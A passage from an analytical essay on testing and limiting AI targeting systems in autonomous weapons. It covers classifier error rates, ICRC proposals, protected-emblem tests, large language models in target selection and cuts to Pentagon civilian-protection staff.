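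The case is easiest to make for distinctive military objects. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. A transmitter's signal can be measured, and it indicates a military radar far more reliably than a person's posture indicates a fighter. Warships and incoming missiles also have features that few civilian objects share.

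Critics reply that even if a distinctive object is easier to recognize, identifying it correctly does not make the attack lawful. A radar may stand beside a hospital, and the attacker must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A tank crew may be trying to surrender. An enemy who knows which signal the weapon homes in on can put a decoy transmitter in a residential street.

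Testers could settle part of the dispute by giving soldiers and a machine the same recordings, with the time limits and supporting information they would have in combat, and counting how often each attacked civilians or missed real threats. The reported figures for soldiers and Maven on tanks are a rough early version of this comparison, but they may not apply to newer models. The test would also have to be large. If soldiers mistook 2 per cent of civilians for fighters and the machine mistook 1 per cent, testers would need about 2,300 civilians in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of confirming the difference.

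Soldiers and a classifier can have the same average error rate but pose different risks. Suppose that soldiers misidentify 2 per cent of civilians in each of 50 equally populated districts, while a classifier makes no mistakes in 49 of them and misidentifies every civilian in the fiftieth. Both have an error rate of 2 per cent, but the classifier's mistakes are all in one district, and every weapon that uses it would make them. Supporters can fairly answer that one software update could correct every copy, which is impossible with soldiers, though someone must first discover the error.

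### Limits on place, time and target

A middle position accepts some autonomous weapons under strict conditions. In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For the rest, it proposed human supervision and limits on the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Others who share this approach also call for repeated testing whenever conditions change.

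Limits on a weapon's use resemble an operational design domain. Supporters have to show only that a classifier works within those limits, for example on missiles approaching a ship in an empty stretch of sea. Limits also reduce harm without improving the classifier. For example, a weapon that wrongly identifies 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles as military will wrongly select about five if it searches a large area for a day and passes 5,000 civilian vehicles. If it searches a small area for ten minutes and passes 20, it will wrongly select about one vehicle in every 50 uses.

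People who doubt that status is visible reply that civilians can enter the area after the commander has approved it. Just Security gives the example of a semi-autonomous weapon, which the directive allows to attack a "particular formation of enemy tanks" that an operator has selected. If a swarm of drones arrives 20 minutes later and the tanks have scattered to find cover, it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks, or whether those would still be the targets the operator chose. A five-minute time limit might avoid this problem but would make the weapon useless at longer range.

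Supervision also fails when communication is lost, although limits built into a drone still work. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous, can operate where jamming has cut the radio link. If a convoy of refugees then enters the area, nobody can send the drone that information.

Those who expect machines to outperform soldiers object that strict limits could prevent the use of a system where it would have made fewer mistakes than people, and that waiting for new tests can leave troops exposed. Hegseth made a stronger version of this argument in January 2026, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The passage KJZZ quotes contains no estimate of either risk. Delay does harm in war, but a commander can weigh that harm against the danger of misidentification only if somebody has measured how often misidentifications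 happen.

Repeated testing is the most useful part of the middle position and the hardest to carry out. It requires labelled examples from the place where the weapon will operate, and that place may be under fire. Test data for missiles over open sea may stay valid for years, but labels for buildings in a city where families are moving into schools and offices can be out of date within days.

### The proposal to test for protected emblems

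According to a Just Security article, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers or other humanitarian actors, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article also says that protected emblems appear to be missing from military training data or treated as background. Public policy documents can support the claim about requirements, but the claim about training data is an inference, because outsiders cannot inspect most of those datasets or the classified test plans.

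The article proposes pass/fail tests in which a targeting algorithm must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that the system had been validated for local aid organisations and civilian conditions, and the ICRC would help set standards for the training data. The local check is especially valuable because many aid organisations use their own logos instead of the red cross or red crescent, and these logos vary from one war to another.

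A pass/fail test would need to include cases with lawful targets, because otherwise an algorithm that never recommended a strike would pass. The footage would also need to cover the same range of distances, light and sensors as any other test of emblem detection.

A strict rule against recommending attacks on hospitals and other sites marked with protective emblems would stop the algorithm from recommending some lawful attacks. Armed forces may object to this because enemies misuse emblems, and because a hospital can lose its protection, normally after a warning, if someone uses it for acts harmful to the other side. But people could still examine these cases themselves, so the drawback seems small compared with the danger of a system that has never been tested on a red crescent.

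### Whether adoption has outrun testing

Human rights groups already criticized US policy before the Iran war. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, but accepted that it showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process for testing and use.

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that the problem now extends to software that helps people choose targets. They say the military has adopted large language models, which generate text and can summarise or rank information, much faster than anyone has learned to test them for such work. The companies that make the models set most of their own safety tests, and these do not cover the law of war. Shoker and Dorsey want testers to examine the whole process, including the data, screen, operator and time available, and want states to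 prove before deployment that the process can operate within the law.

Their criticism applies to the Minab strike, because testing a model alone would not reveal a false database entry. According to Shoker and Dorsey, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. If only 1 per cent of the target records were wrong, more than 130 of those targets would have been mistaken.

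Requiring proof before deployment goes further than current US rules. No test can cover every condition, so a workable requirement would call for evidence that a classifier performs well under stated conditions and a plan for detecting when it is operating outside them. The Pentagon responds to critics by saying that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Judging that claim would require knowing how often commanders reject a recommendation, as it would for Israel's Gospel system.

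### Cuts to civilian protection and the new map layer

People who check targets for civilians are a safeguard that does not depend on a classifier. According to Just Security, the Pentagon planned more than 100 reforms in 2022 after reports of mistaken airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The plan included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support commands around the world.

The Department of War's (formerly Department of Defense) *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) gives the centre's staff as about 40 in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. It calls this a cut of about two-thirds, but a fall from 40 to nine is about 78 per cent. It attributes the cut to changed priorities and says the centre has kept critical skills and continues its legally required work.

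Two defence officials told The Intercept (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026) that civilian-protection staffing was unchanged in July 2026 and that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. At US Central Command, which ran the campaign in Iran, the civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one. A May report by the Pentagon's inspector general described civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive".

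The cut also makes it harder to learn how classifiers fail. That same year, the Pentagon ended a project for a database of civilian harm. Without good records of which strikes hit civilians and why, analysts cannot calculate an error rate, and engineers have no labelled failures they can use to improve a system.

The centre developed two tools before and during the cuts. One, a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System, adds information about civilians to the map that commanders use. A defence official told The Intercept that the layer gives civilians better protection. The annual report says it can support targeting and planning, and describes work to adapt it for exercises and headquarters. The report does not state how many schools or hospitals the layer contains or how many of its entries are correct.

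The other tool is an AI assistant that analyses information about civilians. In an Army exercise, it cut the time staff needed to validate this information by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the Pentagon's claims for either tool, and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy. Faster validation could let staff check more sites, or it could let commanders approve more targets with the same number of checks.

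An independent test of the map layer would be fairly simple. To measure its accuracy, testers could choose a random sample of schools, clinics and shelters from local records, including some that had recently moved or occupied former military buildings, and count how many the layer showed correctly. To see whether planners used the layer, testers could give them a list of targets that included some of those sites, with and without the layer, and record how many of those sites the planners removed.
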